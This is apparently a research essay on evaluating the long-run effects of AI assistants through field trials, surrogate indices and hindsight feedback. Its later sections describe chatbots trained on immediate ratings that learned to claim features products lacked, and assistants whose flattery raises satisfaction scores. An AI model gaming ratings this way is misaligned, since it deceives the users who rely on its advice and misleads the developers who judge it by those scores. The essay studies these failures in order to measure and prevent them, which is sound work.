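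Observational studies cover longer periods than the trials do. According to The Decoder, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,000 students in China and found that homework marks rose by 18% in the six months after students first used AI, while marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Marks in the national entrance exams fell by a similar amount, but the full decline took about two years to appear. If these findings are right, a trial lasting one term would miss much of the harm.

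However, students who take up AI may already be losing interest in their schoolwork, so these falls could overstate its effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) partly addresses this by separating mathematics problems that AI can easily solve from those it can't. Students began finishing the first kind faster when unsupervised, and later remembered less of that material in supervised tests. A general loss of interest should have affected both kinds of problem. The study infers AI use from these patterns, though, rather than assigning it.

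People's ability to work without AI also matters in their jobs, and AI's effect on it may depend on what they already knew. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite a study of software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then did substantially worse on a test taken without it.

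### An average that hid gains and losses

A trial of business advice provides the clearest evidence that the same assistant can help some people and harm others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen half free use of a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

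The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the adviser became available and four times over about two months afterwards. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one score, and split the businesses into a weaker and a stronger half based on their results before the trial.

| Businesses | Effect of the adviser (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
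|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | no clear change |

The overall effect of +0.05 is the average of the other two. The adviser seems to have cost half its users money, but an analyst who looked only at the average would conclude that it was harmless and perhaps slightly useful. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates the loss for weaker businesses at nearly 10% and reports that stronger ones may have gained over 15%.

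The loss among the weaker half is better established than the gain among the stronger half, because only the loss is still statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects. Each half is compared with control-group businesses that started at a similar level, so a natural drift back towards the average can't explain the difference.

Otis and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, along with comparisons by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed a difference. Registration matters because researchers who divide participants in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems worse off just by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is about 64%.

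The owners reported their own revenue and profit, so these figures are less reliable than exam marks or bank records. Owners with the adviser may have wanted to please the researchers, but that would probably have made their results look better, so it doesn't easily explain the losses in the weaker half.

The problem would not have been visible in usage logs. Weaker owners sent an average of 18.6 messages and stronger ones 15.5, and both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they used it differently. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 points higher among weaker owners who had it. Discounts and advertising don't always bring in enough customers to cover their cost. Stronger owners were more likely to choose ideas that suited their business. One started renting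 out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

In the same descriptions, about 11% of the stronger owners who had the adviser mentioned it without being asked, compared with about 2% of the weaker ones. A developer who collected success stories would therefore have heard mostly from the people the adviser had helped.

Otis and colleagues found these patterns by exploring the text after the trial, so the patterns are less certain than the main result. They may still explain why other trials have found more even effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports field experiments in online retail, found little evidence that larger and smaller sellers benefited differently. Users of a general adviser have to work out which suggestions to follow, whereas a tool that does one narrow job leaves them few decisions to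 get wrong.

The last survey ended on 5 November 2023, and the researchers' later summary, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), covers the same months. Nobody knows whether the weaker businesses recovered. A discount that loses money in October could win customers who return the following year, but the owner could go bankrupt before then. Longer-term evidence may come from *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026), which includes a final survey of sales and profits planned for 2027.

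### People judging symptoms with a chatbot

How much a health assistant helps also depends on what its users ask and which advice they take. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of common medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be causing the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

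When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5% and 44.2%, respectively. These people were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users' answers. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving only part of the necessary information, and most of them never supplied the rest. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the rate the models achieved alone. Many users then left it out of their answers. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and users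 were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. One user explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Common substitutes for testing real people did not predict these failures. Some models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. When another language model played the patient, it did better than real people and tended to fail on different scenarios.

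This trial tested decisions made within minutes by people who were not ill. A good decision usually helps, but its effect on health depends on what happens next. Someone who makes the wrong decision about a cold will recover anyway, and someone who underestimates a serious infection may see a doctor the next day when it gets worse. But a person with bleeding around the brain may die if they follow the advice one of the models gave, which was to lie down in a dark room. Real patients can also describe pain they feel, and may take more care than people paid £2.25 for a survey. Newer models than those tested, which dated from 2024, may be better at asking for missing details, but only another trial with real users could show whether that is enough to improve people's decisions.

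### What happened to patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patients' health, although the AI in their trial advised clinicians. For the 2025 trial, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (clinicians with three years of training) at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without a system that ran on GPT-4o. The system read their notes during each consultation and flagged possible mistakes. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days for each of more than 9,000 patients.

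Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, so an unusually sick neighbourhood could distort the raw comparison. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit or a large harm, but a small benefit remains possible.

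Other measures looked much better. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan if the clinician had used the AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical system in the same clinics, had also found that clinicians made fewer errors with the AI. Clinicians thought the system helped them reason about diagnoses. Patients, who never saw it, were equally satisfied in both groups.

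Better decisions may not have clearly led to better health for several reasons. About 98% of patients did well without AI, which left little room for improvement, and treating a condition such as high blood pressure makes little difference within 14 days. Clinicians also didn't always take good advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. In most of these cases, the experts thought the clinician's response to the warning was unjustified.

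Hospital admissions and deaths would be a more convincing measure than treatment failure, but only 31 patients in the main analysis were admitted or died. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Most researchers will have to rely on earlier and more common measures, such as the quality of a clinician's notes. In this trial, the quality of notes improved without a clear change in patients' health.

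## Can short-run measures predict long-run effects?

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. In cancer trials, for example, they often judge a treatment by tumour size, because it takes years to find out how long patients survive. A good surrogate could tell a developer within weeks whether a new version of its assistant will help people. But surrogates work only under strong assumptions, which become less plausible once a developer trains its assistant to score well on the surrogate.

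### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures, because any one of them is likely to miss something. Their method needs two sets of data. One is a short experiment, which records who got the treatment and how they did early on, but ends before the outcome arrives. The other covers different people and records both their early results and their later outcomes, but not whether they had the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

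1. Use the past data to learn how the early measures predict the later outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the new experiment, in both the treatment group and the control group.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The prediction is called the *surrogate index*. In symbols, it is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the later outcome, S is the set of early measures and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The average is over people in the past data.

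Suppose a developer wants to know how a new version of its mathematics tutor will affect exam marks in three months. In its past data, each extra point on a weekly quiz is associated with 0.6 extra exam marks, and each extra homework assignment completed with 0.5. After two weeks, students with the new version score 3 points higher on the quiz but have completed one fewer homework assignment. The index combines these results to predict a gain of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.3 marks. Without it, the developer would have to guess whether the better quiz scores made up for the missing homework.

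### What has to be true

The method depends on three assumptions. Below, W is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the rest, and P is the dataset a person belongs to. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment. Among people who start out alike, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
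- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. Among people who start out alike and have the same early results, those who had the treatment do no better or worse later than those who didn't.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. People who start out alike and have the same early results go on to have the same spread of outcomes in the experiment as in the past data.

Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that the early measures miss. Smaller classes, for instance, may raise pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't measure. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such routes as common.

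The index can also fail if something unmeasured affects both the early results and the outcome. Keen students may do well in both quizzes and exams, so part of the past correlation between quiz scores and exam marks reflects keenness. A tutor that raises quiz scores doesn't necessarily make students keener, so it may raise exam marks by less than the index predicts.

For example, Carrell and West found no sign that Air Force Academy professors' effect on calculus marks carried over to later courses. An index based on calculus marks would predict that a professor who raises them also raises later marks, because students with high calculus marks presumably tend to do well in later courses too.

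Researchers can't check surrogacy or comparability when they use the index as intended, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. They therefore test the method on old experiments whose long-run results they already have.

### A test on nine years of employment

Athey and colleagues used data from GAIN, a job-training programme that California ran in the 1980s for people on welfare. In Riverside County, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points.

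The researchers tried to predict this result without using it. They used data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to build an index based on employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters, then applied it to the early results from Riverside.

| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
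| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

(Effects are in percentage points. The true nine-year effect was 6.4.)

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the actual long-run effect. The early effect alone was nearly twice as large as the long-run effect, because the programme's benefit faded. The index's standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the full nine years. A prediction leaves out later events that have nothing to do with the programme, such as a factory closing, so it is less noisy than the outcome.

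The test was easier than predicting a separate later outcome, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for almost a third of the total effect. A researcher at the time also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched the results of finished trials, so that others know which early measures to use and how long to wait.

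They also used the Riverside outcomes to check the assumptions. Among people whose outcomes were the same in the first six quarters, the employment rate over the nine years was only 0.4 percentage points higher for those in the programme than for those outside it, which is consistent with surrogacy. But the test was imprecise and could have missed a difference of 1.5 points.

Comparability did not hold when tested, because employment in Riverside was about 1 point lower than among people elsewhere with similar early results. This seems to have had little effect on the estimate, probably because a difference that applies equally to everyone in Riverside cancels when we subtract one group's result from the other's. A difference in how strongly early work predicts later work would remain in the estimate.

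Most of the index's precision comes from these assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

### Underestimates and overestimates

The index did much worse on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) randomly split the data from the programme's randomised trial in two, so the two parts were comparable by design. They hid the later outcome in one part and the treatment in the other, then used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth. The index gave an effect of $7.05, compared with the trial's own estimate of $15.30.

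They suggest that the early earnings made the index misleading. Trainees earned less at first because they were in training instead of working. In the past data, people with low early earnings tended to be less able and went on to earn little, so the index counted the trainees' temporary drop in earnings as a sign of low later earnings. A tutor that makes students work through each problem could be underrated in the same way, because slow progress usually means that a student is struggling.

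Hung and Chen adjust for the hidden cause, here ability, using two further measurements that reflect it. One must be unrelated to the early results except through ability and other known characteristics. The other must be unrelated to the later outcome once we know the early results, ability and those characteristics. For these measurements, they used whether a person held a high school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. In the simplest version, the analyst predicts the first measurement from the second and the other data, then uses that prediction to adjust for ability. Adding both measurements to the usual index without this adjustment hardly changed its estimate.

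The new method gave $16.43, close to the trial's result. But its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, so the agreement may be partly luck. The choice of measurements is also debatable, since a certificate could help someone get an early job and fluent English could help them get promoted. And the method still assumes that the programme has no effect on later earnings except through the early measures.

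Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index more broadly, using nine randomised trials in poorer countries that measured outcomes 5 to 20 years after programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, whichever statistical method they used to build it. They attribute this to missing surrogates and prediction errors. The index's standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the real long-run outcomes.

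An error of 0.05 is small compared with the effect of a successful cash grant but large compared with the effects of many assistants. It could hide most of the yearly gain in the two-year Tennessee trial of an AI tutor.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower limit on the true effect. This would be risky for assistants, because the index can also overestimate the effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that early success often attracts further investment. For instance, a school might move pupils with good quiz scores into an advanced class. In past data, the link between quiz scores and later outcomes would then include the benefit of the class, so the index would predict too large a gain from a tutor that raises quiz scores but gets nobody into the class.

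### Evidence from online platforms

Website and app companies have the most experience with surrogates because they run thousands of short experiments a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 experiments at Netflix that compared 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms with existing ones. They used the first 14 days of a daily measure to predict its average over 63 days.

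The prediction and the real result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure should be judged against a baseline of about 79%, which is how often a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have been right. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a clear benefit after 63 days, and none turned out to be clearly harmful. Using the index would have identified 65% of all the versions with a clear benefit.

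Netflix may still benefit from using two-week results, even though they miss some improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, and two-week experiments allow up to four times as many. But they predicted a 63-day average from the first 14 days of the same measure, and those days were included in the average. An AI assistant's developer would have to predict a different kind of measure, such as an exam mark from two weeks of conversations.

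*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions often involved the quality of content. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and rose above that of the comparison group.

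Assistants may be more prone to such reversals than most products, because people respond to flattery immediately, as they do to clickbait. The platforms' long-run outcomes were also mostly activity and revenue, not benefits to users.

The experts preferred to estimate the link between early and late effects from past experiments rather than from users' ordinary behaviour. If the versions that raised an early measure in those experiments also tended to raise the later outcome, the link can't be due to keen users scoring well on both. This method requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measures in the index, and few companies have that many.

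Luck can also create a false link between early and late effects. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look good, even if the new version does nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

### Treatments that continue

GAIN helped people for a while and then stopped, but an assistant usually keeps affecting its users for as long as they use it. The standard index leaves out this continuing effect, as if everyone went back to the old version when the experiment ended.

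Suppose an assistant lowers a student's unaided test score by 1 point every week, and 90% of any difference in scores lasts from one week to the next. If eₜ is the total effect after t weeks, then

eₜ = 0.9eₜ₋₁ − 1

After a four-week experiment, the effect is −3.4 points. In past data from students without the assistant, a 3.4-point difference would have shrunk to 0.3 after another 22 weeks, so the index predicts an effect of −0.3 at week 26. If the student keeps using the assistant, the true effect by then is −9.4.

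Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* by using the experiment to learn how one period's measures lead to the next period's while the treatment continues, then applying that relationship repeatedly to project later periods. In the example above, four weeks of data would be enough to estimate both the 90% and the weekly loss of 1 point, and from those to calculate the −9.4.

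In two experiments with more than a million users each at WeChat, a Chinese social network, the method reduced the error from bias by 59.8% on average compared with two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. The method assumes that the measures in each period capture everything about the earlier treatment that matters later. It also can't predict a change in the pattern, such as a student stopping homework altogether in the third month.

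### Correcting past records with a short experiment

Sometimes the past data show who had the treatment, but people chose for themselves whether to have it. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) shows how a short experiment can correct for this self-selection.

Class size is one example. In Project STAR, a randomised experiment in Tennessee, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.18 on a standardised scale. In New York's school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.09 lower in third grade and 0.18 lower in eighth grade. If small classes work equally well in both places, the New York figures must reflect selection, perhaps because struggling pupils were more likely to be in small classes.

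The Tennessee data have no eighth-grade scores, so the researchers estimate them from the New York data. In the simplest version of the method, they take New York pupils in small classes and find the average eighth-grade score for each third-grade score. They then average these results, weighting each by how common that third-grade score was in Tennessee's small classes. They do the same for regular classes, and the difference between the two averages is the estimated effect. This effect was positive, unlike the raw New York figure. A later version, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025), estimates that making third-grade classes 25% smaller raises high school graduation rates by 0.7 percentage points.

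The key assumption, called latent unconfoundedness, is that the same hidden factors distort both the early and the later comparison. This is weaker than the surrogate index's assumption, because it allows that small classes may affect eighth-grade scores other than through third-grade scores. But a factor that matters only later, such as a good secondary school near the schools with small classes, would still bias the result. The method also assumes that what holds in Tennessee holds in New York, which the data can't confirm.

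A school system could use this approach to study assistants if it had exam marks and knew which students had used one. It would run a short randomised trial with a quiz at the end, and use the results to correct the comparison of exam marks between students who had used an assistant and those who hadn't. A developer can't do this for a new version, because nobody has used it for long enough.

### Satisfaction and flattery

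Suppose a developer finds in its records that users who were one standard deviation more satisfied later scored 2 points higher on a well-being scale. If a new version raises average satisfaction by half a standard deviation, the predicted gain in well-being is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point.

But half of the rise comes from flattery, which users enjoy but don't otherwise benefit from. Only a quarter of a standard deviation comes from better help, so the true gain is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points. If the flattery also lowers users' long-run outcomes by 0.7 points, perhaps by making them less willing to make up after a quarrel, the true effect is −0.2, while the index still predicts +1.

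This is a failure of surrogacy. A user of the old version and a user of the new one may be equally satisfied, but the second is satisfied partly because of flattery and can expect a worse outcome. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with advertisements. If a company learns from honest advertisements that clicks lead to purchases, it will overestimate the purchases from a clickbait advertisement that gets clicks from people with no interest in the product.

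Collecting more data wouldn't help. With 100,000 users in each group, and if we ignore uncertainty about the 2 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0.98 to 1.02 and exclude the true gain of 0.5. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such narrow intervals leave out uncertainty about the assumptions, and that a precise but wrong prediction can badly damage trust in the method.

A second early measure may reduce the error. For advertisements, Athey and colleagues suggest also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website, which clickbait is less likely to increase. The developer of an assistant could also measure how often users finish what they set out to do, which flattery alone shouldn't increase.

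### Training on a surrogate

A surrogate can work well for years and then fail once a developer starts to optimise it. Suppose a version's rating is the sum of two parts, one from real help and one from flattery, which vary independently across candidate versions and follow bell curves. If a developer picks a version for its high rating, the share of its advantage that comes from real help is, on average,

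h² ÷ (h² + f²)

where h and f are the standard deviations of the two parts. If candidates differ three times as much in help as in flattery, the share is 90%, and the rating is a good guide. But a developer that keeps choosing the highest-rated version will use up the easy ways to be more helpful. Once the remaining candidates differ equally in help and flattery, the share falls to 50%, as in the example above. An index that the developer built from older data would still credit the whole rise to help.

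Training a model on a score can make this happen faster than using the score to choose between finished versions, because training adjusts the model towards whatever raises the score. If agreeing with users is easier to learn than giving them better advice, more of the increase in the score will come from agreement. This may be part of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update.

Sigerson and colleagues call the general problem "metric gaming". In their example, a company notices that people who are active on day 7 of an experiment tend to be active on day 60. It sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day 7, but activity that day no longer predicts activity on day 60, because those people opened the app in response to the notification.

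A developer can slow this down by keeping some early measures out of training and using them only for evaluation. But if it tests hundreds of versions and releases those that do best on a measure, it is still optimising that measure. It therefore needs to compare the surrogate with real outcomes after each major change in training.

### Better early measures

A good early measure should be hard to improve without also improving the long-run outcome. For learning, the best candidate is probably unaided performance, such as the score on a test that students take a week later without the assistant. An assistant can't raise that score by pleasing students or doing their work for them. It could still drill them on the kinds of questions the test uses, so the questions should vary and cover more than one week's topic.

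To validate the short test, researchers would run at least one trial that lasts until the final exam. They would first check whether the test predicted the assistant's effect on exam marks. They would then compare students with and without the assistant who had the same test scores and starting ability. If those with the assistant still did worse in the exam, the test must have missed part of the assistant's effect. The trial has to be large, because a difference could easily go undetected in a small one.

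For practical problems, a developer could track completed steps, such as whether someone applied for a job or saw a doctor. These are closer to the outcome than a rating, especially if a record confirms them. But an assistant can make a step easier without making it more useful. Someone who sent 30 job applications in the past had probably put effort into them, but an assistant can now write 30 in an hour. So researchers would have to check whether a version of the assistant that increases applications also leads to more people having jobs six months later. Some steps are also mistakes. In the Kenyan trial, weaker businesses seem to have lost money by acting on the adviser's suggestions.

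Verified decisions address that problem. Someone other than the user checks whether the decision was right, for example by asking doctors whether a patient chose the right level of care, or by comparing the fees on a saver's chosen fund with those on similar funds. Validation would use later medical or account records, because better decisions don't always lead to clearly better results, as in the Nairobi clinics.

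Having a language model judge these decisions or play the user adds a second surrogate to the first, according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026). The estimate may be wrong if the model's output is a poor substitute for what people would do now, or if what people do now doesn't predict what happens to them later.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. The validation also applies only to changes similar to those tested in the experiments. An index that correctly predicts the effect of better hints in a mathematics tutor may fail when the developer adds a voice or a memory of past conversations, because these can affect students in ways that the earlier experiments didn't test.

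## Does asking users later, or simulating what follows, give a better rating?

Someone who rates advice at the end of a chat is partly rating her own forecast of how it will turn out. If an assistant tells her that a television has the resolution she needs, she may give the advice five stars before she buys the television. Because the assistant influences her forecast, it can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. With *hindsight feedback*, she rates the advice after seeing what followed from it, or a simulation of what would follow.

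Training chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome greatly improved them in shopping tasks, where advice is clearly right or wrong. Asking users after the real outcome has proved harder, because few reply, and those who do may credit or blame the advice for luck or forget where it came from. Both approaches work least well for decisions such as a change of career.

Hindsight feedback is unrelated to the hindsight effect that Hayley found in the return gap. That effect comes from the weights in a calculation and would appear even if no investor ever judged a decision.

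### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RLHS*, define the problem formally. After a conversation, the user acts, and her actions bring good or bad results over the next N steps. Her utility is

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

where rₜ is how good step t is by her own preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later results count for less. She can't know U when the chat ends, so any rating she gives has to rely on an estimate:

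- **Foresight value** is the average of U if the world is as the user believes it to be after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value** is the average of U if the world is as a separate model predicts it to be.

The assistant's words affect what the user does under both foresight and hindsight value. But they affect the expected result of her actions only under foresight value, as long as the separate model hasn't read the conversation. For example, falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution raises foresight value but not hindsight value.

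### Shopping with a chatbot

To test this, Liang and colleagues built a chatbot for an online shop. It sees a table with the prices and eight features of three products. The customer can't see the features, and sometimes can't see the prices, so she has to ask. She has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and ends by buying one product or none. Her true utility is

- 0 if she buys nothing
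- −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

During training, a large language model played the customers. It compared the service at two shops, and the researchers trained smaller models to give replies like those it preferred. It made the comparison either straight after the chats (immediate feedback) or after choosing a product and finding out whether it met the requirement (simulated hindsight).

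Training the chatbot on immediate feedback made customers steadily more satisfied while their utility fell. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products lacked. Training on simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility. The table gives the final results for Llama 2 7B, one of the smaller models, under two common training methods. PPO first builds a preference model, and DPO trains on the customers' preferences directly.

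| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A customer who leaves without buying anything scores 0, so the chatbots with near-perfect satisfaction did worse than if customers had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses. Another of their models, trained only on shopping, also made fewer false statements in unrelated tests if its training had used hindsight.

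The researchers then let 200 people shop with two versions of a chatbot. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns as a measure of regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
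| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared the two versions by immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, and might have released the worse one. The better version was easy to identify from the later ratings. However, the purchases were imaginary, and participants learned the truth within minutes, while they still remembered the chat. The study therefore shows the value of knowing the result, but it involved none of the problems of waiting for it.

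A customer with accurate hindsight can still be misled, because she learns only about the product she bought. In one conversation, a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and it met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain. Most users of an assistant also never see what would have happened if it had answered differently.

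### Can an inaccurate simulation help?

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because if its errors are unrelated to what the assistant said, the assistant can't get a better rating by misleading the user about the result. They tested this by replacing the large model that simulated the results with Llama 2 7B, the same small model they were training. Under PPO, utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the large model but far above the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

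This works if the errors are random, but not if the simulation consistently favours some choices. Suppose a user would score 50 for life satisfaction if she stayed in her job and 40 if she joined a start-up, but the simulation overrates start-ups and predicts 55 for joining. An assistant would get a higher rating if it talked her into joining, and exaggerating the start-up's prospects would be a good way to do so. It would therefore have an incentive to mislead her again, even though the simulation isn't given the conversation.

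A simulator's errors are more likely to matter when the same model is also the assistant. If the model wrongly believes that a profession is short of workers, it will recommend that profession and then simulate a successful career in it.

Personal advice also makes it hard to keep the conversation out of the simulation. In the shopping task, the facts come from a product table. When someone asks whether to confront her manager, nearly all the information about the manager comes from the chat. The simulation needs this information to be useful, but the chat may also reflect whatever the assistant led her to believe. A developer could ask the user to describe her situation before the assistant replies and give the simulation only that description. This would exclude the assistant's influence, but also anything useful she mentioned later.

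Finally, the definition of utility assumes that the user's preferences stay the same. If an assistant turns a user into a conspiracy theorist, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, the user may later be grateful for its advice.

### What happens when researchers ask later

A simulation is unnecessary if users can report what happened, but the biggest obstacle is getting them to reply. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment with a basic chatbot that ran on the same model. The 866 conversations yielded 460 immediate surveys but only 95 replies to a follow-up 14 days later, and only 59 of those replies came from people who had seen a doctor in the meantime.

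| Participant's answer | Agent | Basic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat: I feel prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Straight after the chat: I am satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| After the appointment: it matched what I was told to expect | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| After the appointment: I raised the topics I had prepared | 71.7% | 69.2% |

The immediate differences were statistically significant and the later ones weren't. This doesn't show that the benefit disappeared, because only 13 of the 59 people had used the basic chatbot. The researchers would have needed about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the third row. Doctors also rated some of the conversations, and their ratings didn't correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, which is another reason to want evidence from the appointment itself.

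A low response rate distorts the results more if unhappy users are less likely to reply. Suppose version A of an assistant gives good advice to 60% of its users and version B to 80%. If half of the users who got good advice answer a follow-up but only a tenth of the others do, 88% of version A's replies will be positive and 95% of version B's. The follow-up would still rank the versions correctly, but it would make both look better than they are and shrink the difference from 20 points to 7. If one version also made users less likely to reply, the ranking could be wrong.

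The film recommendation site MovieLens had even fewer usable follow-ups, but they suggest that people's forecasts can be accurate. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 26,020 of its members' forecasts of how they would rate a film they hadn't seen. Only 551, about 2%, were followed by a usable rating, typically after about two months. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions, and on average were close to the later ratings.

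In a companion experiment with a similar survey, members made their forecast after seeing only the film's title and poster, without the site telling them what to expect. This suggests that the assistant's influence is part of the problem with foresight. A developer could therefore ask users what they expect before the assistant gives its advice. But people have seen hundreds of films and may change career only once or twice, so their career forecasts are probably much worse. The 551 ratings also come mostly from people who chose to watch the film, so they provide little evidence about the films that members avoided.

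Some follow-ups come too early or ask about the wrong thing. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. On the last day, they answered whether they regretted telling the model about themselves. Regret was no different whether or not the model had used personal information about them. But this question doesn't measure how the advice turned out, and most of the advice couldn't yet have had much effect on a relationship.

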